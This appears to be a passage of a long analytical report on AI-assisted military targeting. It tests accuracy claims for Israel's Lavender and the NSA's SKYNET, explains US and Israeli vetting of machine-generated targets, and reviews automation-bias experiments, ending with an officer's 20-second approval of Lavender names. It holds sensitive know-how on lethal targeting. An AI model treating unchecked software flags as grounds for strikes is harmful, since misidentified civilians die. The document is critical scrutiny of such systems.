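The 90 per cent accuracy figure can also be checked without access to the system, by comparing it with estimates of how many members the armed groups had. If 90 per cent of Lavender's 37,000 names were right, there must have been at least 33,300 real members. Before the war, Israeli officials commonly put Hamas's military wing at about 30,000 fighters, and most estimates for the smaller Palestinian Islamic Jihad ran to several thousand more. Lavender would therefore have had to find 95 per cent of all members if the combined total was 35,000,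 or 83 per cent if it was 40,000. Either would be remarkable, since Israel had not routinely tracked junior members. Some estimates of Hamas's strength were lower, which makes the accuracy figure even harder to believe. If the two groups had 28,000 members between them, at most 76 per cent of the 37,000 names could have been right.

The 90 per cent and the 37,000 may describe different lists. The sample dates from the first weeks of the war, whereas the 37,000 was a peak, and the officer who gave that number said that the total "changed all the time". This explanation is more likely than the membership estimates being too low or Lavender really being that accurate.

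The 90 per cent accuracy rate would not hold for a longer list. Suppose the system first flagged 20,000 people, of whom 18,000 were members, and officers then lowered the threshold and added 17,000 names, of whom 60 per cent were members. About 76 per cent of the people on the full list would be members and 8,800 would not, although people might still quote the 90 per cent figure. Someone picked at random from the added names would have a 40 per cent chance of being wrongly listed.

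Changing the definition has a similar effect. +972 first says the sample measured "affiliation with Hamas", but later treats the 10 per cent who were not affiliated as the share of targets outside the military wing. The two shares are equal only if every affiliated person in the sample was in the military wing. If some were police or civil defence workers, more than 10 per cent of the sample was outside it.

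An officer told the magazine that mistakes "were treated statistically", meaning that staff could act on a name without knowing whether it was right because the list as a whole was considered good enough. But even with a correct average, staff could only have predicted how many names were wrong. They would still have had to check the individual files to find out which ones.

### Requiring many coincidences

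Flagging only people who show many suspicious signs at once prevents fewer false alarms than it seems to, as Pollanen, a mathematician at Trent University in Canada, shows with an example. There are 1,000 possible signs, such as having been at a particular place, and an innocent person has a 0.5 per cent chance of showing each. The chance that he shows 15 signs chosen in advance is about 3 in 10³⁵. But if a system flags anyone who shows any 15 of the 1,000 signs, far more combinations can trigger a false alarm. An innocent person shows five signs on average and has about a 0.0226 per cent chance of showing 15 or more. In a city of a million innocent people, that means about 226 false alarms.

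Whether 226 is a lot depends on how many targets the system finds. The next table adds 100 targets who show 20 signs on average, and both numbers are assumptions. The number of signs per target follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events, which Pollanen also uses for innocent people.

| Signs required | Innocent people flagged | Targets missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
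| 10 | 31,800 | Under 1% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 226 | 10% | 28% |
| 20 | Fewer than 1 | 47% | 99% |

Stricter criteria work in this model, but they miss nearly half the targets. Pollanen claims in his abstract that adjusting the threshold cannot prevent failure beyond a critical scale. His analysis supports a weaker claim, because precision approaches 100 per cent as the threshold rises, although the system eventually flags almost nobody.

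Innocent people don't all have the same chance of showing the signs. A fighter's neighbour uses the same phone mast, shop and mosque as the fighter, and may know many of the same people. Suppose that 1 per cent of innocent people are relatives, neighbours or colleagues of fighters, and that they show 15 signs on average. About 1,250 of them would reach 20 signs. They would make up almost all the errors, and precision in the bottom row would fall from 99 to 4 per cent.

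Heavier surveillance can also increase false alarms. Pollanen compares two neighbourhoods, each with 100,000 innocent people, where a system flags anyone who shows at least three of 100 signs. Each sign has a 0.5 per cent chance of appearing in one neighbourhood and a 2 per cent chance in the other, because the authorities watch the second more closely. The system flags about 1,400 people in the first and 32,300 in the second, roughly 23 times as many, although each sign is only four times as likely to appear.

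A fixed threshold also flags more innocent people as data accumulate. In another of Pollanen's examples, a border agency monitors 100 signs, each with a 1 per cent chance of a false match, and flags travellers who show at least five. If the number of signs grows by half every year, after four years an innocent traveller will show about five on average, up from one. With the threshold still at five, the share of innocent travellers flagged would rise from 0.4 per cent to about 56 per cent.

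Signs that tend to occur together produce more false positives than independent ones, because several matches may partly reflect the same coincidence. Pollanen tested this on census records of 30,162 people, using 15 indicators such as self-employment and long working hours. A model that treated matches as independent predicted that 3.7 per cent of people would show six or more, but 5.9 per cent did. The gap is modest, and data on income and education are a poor substitute for intercepted calls. Pollanen had no operational surveillance data to test his results against.

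His model also just counts signs, whereas a program like the SKYNET forest learns which combinations matter. It is better to measure such a program's false alarm rate directly, provided the test includes enough neighbours and relatives of real targets. A random sample of a whole country will contain very few of them.

### From wrong flags to deaths

Critics sometimes go straight from these figures to a death toll. Targets are rare, they argue, so most flags are wrong; armed forces strike the people their software flags; therefore they must be killing large numbers of innocent people. The argument can be written as a product:

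people attacked by mistake = people flagged × share of flags that are wrong × share of wrongly flagged people whom the force attacks

SKYNET is the best-known case. In February 2016, Christian Grothoff and J.M. Porup argued in Ars Technica, a technology magazine, that the program might be killing thousands of innocent people. Other accounts varied in how strongly they put the claim. Nextgov wrote that thousands of Pakistanis may have been mislabelled. The University of Milan's *Probabilistic mistakes kill (possibly many innocents)* (2016) called the output a death sentence for the people it labelled, and Privacy International titled its account *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*.

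Couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders were certainly a tiny fraction of Pakistan's phone users. Unless there were many thousands of them, most flags at the tested thresholds would have been wrong.

Patrick Ball, a statistician who directs research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, said that the NSA's assessment of the program's error rates was worthless if it had tested the program on the records used to train it. The analysts took care to avoid this with the couriers, but the slides don't make clear whether the random selectors used to count false alarms were different from those used to train the forest. If they were the same, the published false alarm rates are too low, and the first version would have produced more than 99,000 false alarms.

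The argument is weakest where it assumes that a flag leads to a strike. The Express Tribune's *Explore the data* (2018) gives the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's count of 430 confirmed drone strikes in Pakistan since 2004, with between 2,515 and 4,026 people killed. Even the smaller estimate of 4,400 false alarms is higher than the upper death count for those roughly 14 years, and 99,000 is about 25 times as high. If the agency ever produced such lists, the US didn't attack most of the people on them. Popular Science noted at the time that the government did not seem to treat every match as a threat.

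The dates also weigh against the claim that SKYNET caused thousands of deaths. The slides are from June 2012 and describe the results as preliminary. By July of that year, the think tank New America had counted 310 strikes in Pakistan and 1,870 to 2,873 deaths, according to Inter Press Service's *Report Claims No Pakistani Civilian Deaths from Drones in 2012* (2012). By the end of 2013, its count was 370 strikes and 2,080 to 3,428 deaths, according to The Express Tribune's *At least 1,623 militants killed in US drone strikes*. More than four-fifths of these deaths therefore came before or around the time of the slides. To have caused thousands of them, SKYNET would have had to choose targets for years before its analysts described it as an experiment. An earlier version could have existed, but nothing published shows one in use.

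Martin Robbins questioned in the Guardian whether and how SKYNET's information had been used for targeting at all, according to Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones*. The slides are consistent with its output being a list of leads, since the analysts counted how many high scorers the agency was already watching. Just Security thinks it unlikely that the program chose targets alone, and much more likely that the people who chose them used such analysis as one of several sources. It adds that nobody can be sure without more openness from the government. The NSA was not immediately available to answer Nextgov's questions about how it used the program.

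"Signature strikes" hit people whose behaviour fits a pattern although their names are unknown. Such a strike doesn't show that software recommended the target, because a crew can decide from video alone that a group of armed men looks like a militant unit. The Jordan Times' *Killer algorithms* is among those that disagree, arguing that because the US has admitted attacking unidentified people in Yemen, the crews "almost certainly" acted on software's recommendation. In Pakistan, the CIA appeared to have stopped signature strikes by late 2012, at least for a time, according to a review of that year on Airwars' website. Almost all the recent attacks there had been on named leaders.

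Published counts of civilian deaths from U.S. strikes cover different places and periods. Zenko (2014) averaged three independent trackers and estimated that drones had killed 2,878 people in Pakistan by June 2014, including 376 civilians. ODNI's *Summary of U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016), the official American count, reports 64 to 116 non-combatant deaths and at least 2,372 combatant deaths from 473 strikes in several countries from 2009 to 2015. Just Security's *New American Foundation (NAF) Data* (2016) presents New America's figures for Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, which show at least 98 civilian deaths from 57 strikes in 2009 but only two from 39 strikes in 2015.

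None of these counts is close to thousands of innocent dead, but they are a poor way to detect this kind of error. New America counted people as militants when reliable press accounts described them that way. If a man was killed because his phone behaved like a courier's, the next day's newspaper would probably describe him as a suspected militant, and New America would then count him as a militant. Just Security mentions records in which American officials classified the vast majority of people killed by drones as "unknown".

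The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that SKYNET killed thousands, though it doesn't rule out that a high score contributed to some deaths. Phone data did lead to strikes, as the former drone operator quoted earlier described, but tracking a phone already linked to a named person is different from picking out a phone by its travel pattern.

The base-rate argument is weaker for Lavender, because its targets were less rare and most of its flags may well have been right. But there is stronger testimony that flags led directly to strikes. The officer whom +972 calls B. said that "we took out thousands of people" without going through them one by one. If the military attacked a third of the 37,000 people, chosen regardless of whether the label was right, and 10 per cent of the labels were wrong, it attacked about 1,200 men by mistake, not counting anyone else in their houses. The figure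 of a third is an assumption, because no one has published the number of people attacked because of a Lavender score.

The Israeli military denied to the magazine that any such kill list existed, and says analysts must independently check every target. If they did so and caught nine in ten errors, the 1,200 wrong names would fall to about 120.

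## How analysts verify machine output before a strike

The number of Lavender's misidentifications that led to attacks depends on what Israeli analysts checked, and the rules for those checks are secret. The United States has published much of its procedure, in which several offices review a proposed target in turn, each asking a different question. A wrong voice match can pass every review if nobody asks whether K. really made the call.

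### Stating how sure the analyst is

Before anyone proposes K. as a target, an analyst has to report that he was probably the caller. In the US, such reports must follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, issued the directive. After the September 11 attacks and the agencies' mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, Congress told them to express uncertainty better.

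Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, including how old the information is and whether an enemy may have planted it. They have to separate reported facts from their own assumptions, assess plausible alternatives and acknowledge significant contrary evidence. Words for probability have fixed meanings: "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, "very likely" 80 to 95, and "almost certain" 95 to 99.

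The directive distinguishes the likelihood that K. made the call from the analyst's confidence, which reflects how good the basis for that estimate is. A match score is neither a likelihood nor a confidence level. An analyst could think it very likely that K. was speaking but have low confidence because the voiceprint comes from a single old recording. To avoid confusion, the directive forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence.

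A companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires references that let readers find the original sources. The two directives can improve the reasoning behind any of the four claims in K.'s file. But they don't add a second test of his voice, and they can't help with a claim the report leaves out, such as whether he is still in the rocket unit.

### Target development and vetting

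Once K. is a candidate, targeting staff build an electronic folder on him. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) requires it to contain his name and aliases, an identification number, his function in the armed group, a description and the sources. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, reported the manual's disclosure and highlighted its warning that careless work can have "negative strategic repercussions". The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) updated their general targeting doctrine to match. The Pentagon revised its doctrine again in April 2026, so some details may have changed.

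Staff then send the folder out for vetting, normally by the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the NSA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images. The agencies examine nine elements of the folder, including identification, location, function and sourcing. Each agency can agree, agree with comments, disagree with reasons, or abstain.

An agency with no original reporting must abstain and say why, so that it doesn't add a vote by repeating what another agency told it. If an agency doesn't answer, the staff may not record that as an abstention and must report it to the officer who approves the target.

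In one of the manual's sample folders, for a communications station, two agencies agree and the NSA abstains. The NGA agrees but comments that an area marked "unidentified" on the image is a recreation area, and that the folder should list it among the places where civilians could be harmed. An outside reader with the right expertise can catch this sort of mistake.

Vetting is best at testing status and function, because the agencies vote on whether the database is right about what the person or building does. It's much weaker on location. For an individual, the folder only has to give the last known country, so K. can pass before anyone knows which house he is in. Vetting may not test the voice match either. The CIA may know a great deal about K. and correctly agree that he commands a rocket unit, but have no evidence about who was on the phone.

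The agencies normally have ten working days to reply. In urgent cases they have 48 hours or less, and the requesting command has to justify the hurry. A single request should cover only about 20 targets, so a first day with 1,000 targets would require about 50 requests, most of which staff would need to send long before the war. Folders prepared that early can be out of date by the time war starts. Staff preparing for a possible war must revalidate target images at least every five years. The seven-year-old imagery of the Minab school seems to break this rule, unless somebody reapproved it in between.

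### From validation to release

Validation comes next. A lawyer advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement, and a senior officer decides. Both rely on the facts in the folder. If the folder wrongly describes a schoolteacher as a rocket commander, the lawyer can give correct advice about striking a rocket commander without catching the error.

"Positive identification" usually refers to a judgement made close to the attack. The rules issued to US ground troops in Iraq in 2003 defined it as a reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target. A soldier who sees a man aiming a rocket launcher can have positive identification without knowing the man's name. In the 2016 manual, the term appears only in a sample folder, in a note that the ground commander must confirm positive identification.

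In the last check before weapon release, a crew or controller compares the scene with the order and can call off the attack. They can see whether this is the right building and whether children have come into the yard, but they can't tell from a drone's video who made a phone call the previous evening. If the target's cousin walks out of the house where they expect the target, the video may look just as they expected. If the weapon is a cruise missile aimed at stored coordinates, there may be nobody watching the scene.

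| Check | Question | What it tests | What it can leave untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic standards | How good is the evidence, and how sure is the analyst? | The reasoning behind each claim in the report | Claims the report leaves out |
| Target vetting | Does this person or building do what the folder says? | Status, function | Identity of the caller, present location |
| Target validation | Would an attack be lawful and useful? | Legal and military reasoning | All four factual claims |
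| Positive identification | Is the person or object in view a lawful target? | Status or function | Identity |
| Last check before release | Is this the right place, and who is there now? | Location | Identity, status |

Few of these checks re-examine the identity claim. If the first analyst to review the voice match accepts it too easily, later officers may have little reason to question it.

### The Israeli "incrimination" process

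Israeli officers told +972 Magazine about a slower procedure they called "incrimination". In earlier wars, an officer who wanted approval to kill one person had to cross-check evidence that he was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, find out where he lived and establish when he was at home. These steps gave officers several chances to notice that they had the wrong man. The procedure was practical because the target list contained only a few dozen senior people.

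The Washington Post published a similar account in late 2024, based on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people, many of them anonymous. Three said analysts who maintained Israel's target bank had to confirm their findings with at least two independent sources and keep the information up to date. Five said a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate each target. Aviv Kohavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said analysts used to produce about 50 new targets a year in Gaza. With the Gospel, a machine-learning system that proposes targets, the figure rose to 100 a day.

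The newspaper's sources said the military relaxed its checks when the war began. Analysts had needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to support a Lavender prediction, but two people said the requirement fell to one. A soldier said some poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. Another person said that at times the only corroboration required was that the target was male.

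Checking that a target is male adds very little evidence that he is a fighter. If all fighters are men and half the population is male, the check doubles the odds. If the target comes from a list that is already almost entirely men, it barely changes them.

Vetting a recommendation took between three minutes and five hours, and the unit had about 300 soldiers working around the clock. If all of them had vetted names for eight hours a day, checking Lavender's 37,000 names would have taken about 11 weeks at five hours each, or less than a day at three minutes each. The soldiers had other work too, but the military could still greatly speed up an attack list by deciding that a shorter check was enough.

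The military told the newspaper that its tools had "raised the accuracy of the human-led process", and an intelligence official said an officer has to sign off on every recommendation. The official's statement could be true even if the other accounts are right, because a signature doesn't show what the officer examined.

### When a second source is independent

A second source adds its full weight only if it is independent of the first. Let A be a voice match and B an informant's report that K. made the call. They are independent if both of these hold:

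P(B | A, K. called) = P(B | K. called)

P(B | A, someone else called) = P(B | someone else called)

The second condition protects an innocent caller. It means that when the voice match is wrong, the informant is no more likely than usual to make the same mistake. If both conditions hold, an analyst can multiply the likelihood ratios.

Suppose K. is one of 10,000 people who are equally likely to have made the call. The voice system would match the real caller 90 per cent of the time and anyone else 0.18 per cent of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of 500. About 18 people who didn't make the call would be expected to match, so even if K. matches, the chance that he made the call is under 5 per cent. The US directive's term for a probability this low is "almost no chance".

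An informant in the house, who knows nothing of the match, then says that K. was the caller. He would say so 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 0.8 per cent if it were false, a ratio of 100. The chance that K. was the caller rises to about 83 per cent, or "very likely", which leaves about one chance in six that the agency has the wrong man.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio of the last item | Chance that K. made the call |
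|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.01% |
| Voice match | 500 | 4.8% |
| Voice match and independent informant | 100 | 83% |
| Voice match and a second report from the same handset | About 1 | 4.8% |

The second report in the last row says that "K." spent the night at a farm. Its writer took the name from the voice match and the location from the handset used for the call. Unless K. has a known connection to the farm, the report shows only where the unknown caller was.

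Even a small chance that two sources have a common origin matters. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the informant is just repeating what an intelligence officer told him, the 83 per cent falls to 69. If the chance is 20 per cent, it falls to 17. In this example an independent informant rarely makes mistakes, so even occasional repetition becomes the most likely reason for a false agreement.

Two separate sources can also lead to the same mistake. K.'s brother may have a similar voice, live in the same house and look like K. from across the street. A voice match and a sighting would give analysts good reason to rule out most strangers, but little reason to rule out the brother.

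The sources must also support the same claim. According to The Washington Post, soldiers checked some people Lavender had flagged by comparing real-time photos from inside their homes with stored pictures of Hamas members. One person said that the matches seemed accurate, but that some soldiers worried because nobody had confirmed that the people were still active members. The photos were good evidence of identity and location, but no evidence that Lavender's score was right about active membership.

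### Circular reporting

Circular reporting happens when one piece of information arrives through several channels and people count it several times. Before the invasion of Iraq, France told the US it had information about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium in Niger. In March 2003 the Americans learned that the French assessment was based on the same forged documents the US already held. The US Senate's intelligence committee described this in its 2004 report on prewar intelligence.

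In K.'s case it could take less than a week. On Monday the software matches his voice, and an analyst labels the phone number with his name. On Tuesday another team reports that "K.'s phone" is at a farm. On Wednesday an allied service that received the report sends back a warning that K. is near the farm. By Thursday a program has raised his threat score because the phone called two fighters. The file now has four entries, each from a different office, but if the voice match was wrong, none of them is evidence against K.

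A database that combines sources can make it harder for an analyst to see that several entries have a common origin. It may store the statement "K. uses this number" without the reason anyone believed it. It may also give a copied entry the date it was copied, which makes old information look new. The software may then summarise the entries in one sentence without caveats or combine them into one score, so the analyst no longer sees them separately.

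Agencies can reduce the problem by giving each original recording or interview its own identifier and keeping that identifier in everything they derive from it. An analyst can then count original items instead of reports. The American manual requires target folders to follow ODNI's sourcing rules, which should help but won't catch every case, because an allied service may refuse to reveal where its information came from. When the analyst can't find out, it is safest to assume that the ally's report adds nothing to the match.

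### What a sound check requires

A short note attached to K.'s match could look like this. All the details are invented.

> Software matched this voice to K., and no linguist has listened to the call yet. The call was made on 14 March at 21:40 and lasted 40 seconds on a noisy line. The recording is attached. K.'s voiceprint comes from two calls in 2023 in which a linguist confirmed the speaker. The match has a normalised score of 4 and a likelihood ratio of 500, based on tests on calls of similar length, dialect and quality. The software searched a pool of 10,000 callers. We have not ruled out K.'s brother or a cloned voice. An informant placed K. abroad in February, which counts against the match, and nobody has checked since. The farm report uses the same handset, so it is not a second source.

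A linguist can listen to the recording to check whether the caller said what is in the transcript. For a name match, an analyst can check the original record, which may show a clerk's spelling or an old address that is missing from the profile. The dates show how long K. has had to leave his unit or give away his phone.

The error rate must come from tests on calls similar to the one being analyzed. If nobody has tested the system on such calls, the note should include that fact, and the analyst should treat the match only as a lead. The starting odds that any one person is the speaker depend on the size of the pool of possible speakers.

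Analysts looking for contrary evidence have to ask questions whose answers could show that the match is wrong, such as where K. himself was at 21:40 on 14 March. Watching "K.'s" phone for another week will produce more information about whoever carries it, who may not be K. In the Takhar case, a few inquiries about Zabet Amanullah would have shown that the match was wrong.

The US analytic standards already call for most of the note's contents, including the age of the information, the alternatives and the contrary evidence. Analysts are also expected to describe their methods, which should cover a match made by software. But the directive doesn't mention AI or call for the size of the pool or a tested error rate.

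### Machine findings without a label

According to The Washington Post, the daily reports that Israel's intelligence research division sent to senior commanders did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. An analyst could click through to the underlying information, but the commanders were not told there was any difference. "Everything was treated as the same," one former senior official said. He wasn't sure that even the people preparing the reports knew which was which.

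A commander who knows that a finding came from software can ask for its error rate and for evidence from other sources. If the finding isn't labeled as software output, he may mistake an algorithm's prediction for an informant's report and count it as human confirmation of another algorithm's prediction. The newspaper doesn't report how many findings lacked such a label or link any of them to a particular strike.

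Two former senior military leaders also told the newspaper that an internal audit of tools for processing Arabic found that some failed to understand important slang words and phrases. One tool was less accurate than a human officer would have been. The newspaper gives no error rates, so outsiders can't judge how serious the problem was or whether the military later fixed it.

Another source said that Hamas members often used "batikh", the Arabic for watermelon, as a code word for a bomb, and that the system couldn't tell these conversations from ones about fruit. An Arabic speaker may know from the season or the rest of the call which meaning is likely. But three people said that Unit 8200 had cut Arabic specialists while it hired engineers, which left fewer people able to make that check.

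### American checks in 2026

The 2016 manual allows US commanders to skip vetting but advises against it, warning that doing so may significantly increase their risk. Vetting was still optional in 2026, according to The Decoder, though a former senior intelligence official said skipping it would be unthinkable for strikes on the first day of a new campaign. Centcom reviewed its targets before attacking Iran, but it's unclear whether that review included vetting.

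Staffing has become a problem too. Jack Shanahan, the first head of Project Maven, said he could barely find people for targeting jobs as early as 2017. In 2022 Congress required the Pentagon to set up a civilian protection centre to place specialists in targeting teams. ProPublica's *Pete Hegseth “Defunded and Impeded” Efforts to Protect Civilians* reports that, according to current and former staff, the Pentagon had cut this work by about 90 per cent by the time of the Minab strike. The department's inspector general described civilian protection efforts as largely "inactive". Ten Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth to object, and a Pentagon spokesperson told ProPublica the department would reply to them directly.

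These specialists are more likely to ask what else a building is used for and who lives beside it than to decide whether a voice belongs to K, which isn't their role. Their absence therefore mainly weakens the check on the building's function.

Hegseth says that the military obeys the law and that "humans make decisions". Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, notes that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but does not explicitly limit where the military can use AI to prepare them. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that staff used to move possible targets by hand through eight or nine systems, and that Maven now does this in one system. This probably removes copying errors, but it may also remove some chances for a person to notice something odd in an entry.

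On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives that cannot pass bills, held a hearing on military AI in Washington. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two research institutes and a university, and none speaking for the Pentagon. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI has shaped.

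The American procedure partly supports that warning, since the officer who approves a target depends on facts that somebody else should have tested. A week later, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reported that Democratic lawmakers had written to defence officials, concerned that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it and that this may have led to faulty operations.

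### Fleeting targets and troops under fire

Armed forces can't always wait ten days, or even ten minutes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual has a separate list for "time-sensitive" targets, which need an immediate response because they are valuable and may soon disappear, or because they endanger friendly forces. Delay can also lead to deaths, because a rocket crew can fire and drive away while an analyst is still looking for a second source, then kill people in the next town.

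Troops under fire often need fewer checks because they have better evidence. When soldiers see a man shooting at them, his conduct establishes that he is an enemy, whatever his name. A phone score can only estimate whether someone is an enemy. The people troops check under fire are also more likely to be enemies to begin with, so a short check can give more certainty than a long check of a doubtful voice match.

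Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, who received a briefing on Israel's AI systems in 2021, argues that finding and destroying enemy capabilities faster shortens a war and reduces casualties. That is plausible when the identifications are right. But faster strikes on misidentified people don't shorten a war, and his argument doesn't cover how common such strikes are.

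RUSI notes that armed forces often apply looser rules to targets they find and strike in real time, and have less time to estimate civilian deaths. It adds that Israel apparently made more such strikes as it used up its bank of targets. Rules meant for emergencies can then cover a large part of a campaign, including targets that aren't urgent. A commander who sleeps somewhere different every night may be a fleeting target, but if the military believes a junior member goes home every evening, an analyst usually has time to listen to the recording before a strike.

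## What human reviewers catch and miss

The Israeli military and the Pentagon both answer criticism of their software by pointing to the people who check its output. This answer assumes that a reviewer will usually notice a wrong match. Psychologists have tested this assumption for decades, mostly outside war, and have found that people err in two directions. They may accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, even against contrary evidence (automation bias), or reject it despite good evidence that it is more reliable than their own judgement (algorithm aversion).

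People have contributed to deaths both by deferring to automated systems and by departing from what those systems showed. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes this partly to an error in an automated aid and partly to a practice of defaulting to the automatic settings. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The US Navy's inquiry made a narrower finding, that the system showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported it descending.

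### Telling bias from reasonable reliance

If an analyst agrees with his software 95 per cent of the time, the reason may be that the software is right that often. To find out whether he relies on it too much, researchers need to know the right answer in each case and what he would have said alone. In 20 of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), people answered, saw the machine's advice, then answered again. Accepting wrong advice counts as over-reliance and rejecting correct advice as under-reliance. Someone relies on a tool appropriately if he can tell its good advice from its bad and acts accordingly.

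Labels such as over-reliance can be unfair to the reviewer. If a tool is right nine times in ten and the reviewer cannot check its answers, he may make the fewest mistakes by always accepting them. The experimenter will still record over-reliance in the one case in ten when the tool is wrong. A fair test has to give the reviewer enough information to catch the error.

Automation bias also includes failing to act because a machine gave no warning. Psychologists call this an error of omission, and they call following a machine's wrong advice an error of commission. The Centcom staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence before the Minab strike made an error of omission. Most of the evidence below concerns errors of commission.

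### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and her colleagues invited 529 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to take part in an experiment for a small course credit, and 236 completed it. They compared those cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. After answering, they received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in training. The advice was right or wrong at random. These variations made eight conditions, and a ninth had no advice. The main analysis used the five easier rounds, in which participants could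 check the picture against a guide.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, share of easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Switched to a wrong answer, share of easy rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as algorithm aversion, share of easy rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

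The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The 95 per cent intervals for the adjusted estimates, 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public, don't overlap. But both estimates understate how persuasive the advice was, because they include cases where the person's first answer was already wrong. If people's first answers were about as accurate as in practice, wrong advice overturned roughly 11 per cent of the cadets' correct answers and 35 per cent of the public's.

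The aversion figures are much less informative than they look. The paper describes an analysis of rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but the totals match the number of all easy rounds with AI advice. It also counts people as following advice only if they switched. Someone who answered correctly, got matching advice from the AI and kept the answer therefore seems to count as averse. About half the advice was right, so if such people were not counted as averse, both groups would have had to reject about 90 per cent of correct advice, which is hard to believe.

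Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. However, the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other one, so the cadets were responding to a claim about testing. A reviewer who is told that a tool is 90 per cent accurate is in a similar position.

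The study can't show that military training made the difference. The cadets all attended an American academy, the public came from nine countries, and chatbots became common in the three years between the two surveys. The cadets were also better at the task, although the difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. One of the three researchers works at West Point. The 12-minute surveys also didn't reproduce fatigue or pressure from a commander demanding more targets.

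The AI in the survey was also wrong half the time, which could have made people more careful than they would be at work. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation errors with a tool that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Reviewers may therefore be least prepared for an error after a long run of correct results.

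Horowitz and Kahn's original survey of 9,000 adults suggests that a little knowledge of AI can make people more willing to follow its advice. People with almost no background in AI were relatively reluctant to change their answers after AI advice. Those with a middling background changed them most often, and the rate fell among those who knew more. Horowitz and Kahn counted changes whether or not the advice was right, so the results don't show which group made more errors. Still, an army shouldn't assume that a half-day introduction to AI will make its reviewers more sceptical.

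### Reversing a decision to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a more alarming result. In the first experiment, 135 participants played drone operators. They saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with enemy or civilian symbols. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember whether the symbol had been enemy or civilian. A humanoid robot, which had told them it could make mistakes, agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

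When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases and their decision about killing in 61.9 per cent. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent, little better than chance. When the robot agreed, they nearly always kept their answer and became more confident in it, although the robot agreed or disagreed at random. A second experiment, with virtual robots that varied in how human they looked, produced the same pattern.

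The participants were not military analysts, and Holbrook and colleagues say the task was not meant to reproduce real targeting. The effect may be so much larger than at West Point mainly because participants could not look at the evidence again. The cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, while participants in the drone task had to rely on a fading memory and a robot that sounded sure. An analyst who sees a match score but never opens the recording is closer to the second situation. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments also differed in many other ways.

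No one seems to have repeated the drone experiment with trained targeting staff. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 non-military questions for which confidence was low. When the AI was right, its help raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points. When it was wrong, they did no better than without help, within the margin of error, and they adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

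People may be more skeptical of a machine's advice on moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethical decisions, no participant advised by a robot mentioned following it blindly, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But these are participants' own accounts of their reasoning, and Raees and Papangelis warn that people's stated trust in a system is a poor guide to whether they rely on it appropriately. People may also accept a machine's identification of a voice on a recording even if they would reject its advice on whether to kill the speaker.

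### Lavender's 20-second review

The officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that when Lavender marked someone as a junior militant, he checked that the target was a man, which doesn't take long to tell from a voice. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman's voice meant that the machine had probably made a mistake. If the voice was male, officers had permission to bomb, subject to an estimate of civilian deaths. B. spent about 20 seconds on each name and checked dozens a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human" and served only as a stamp of approval.

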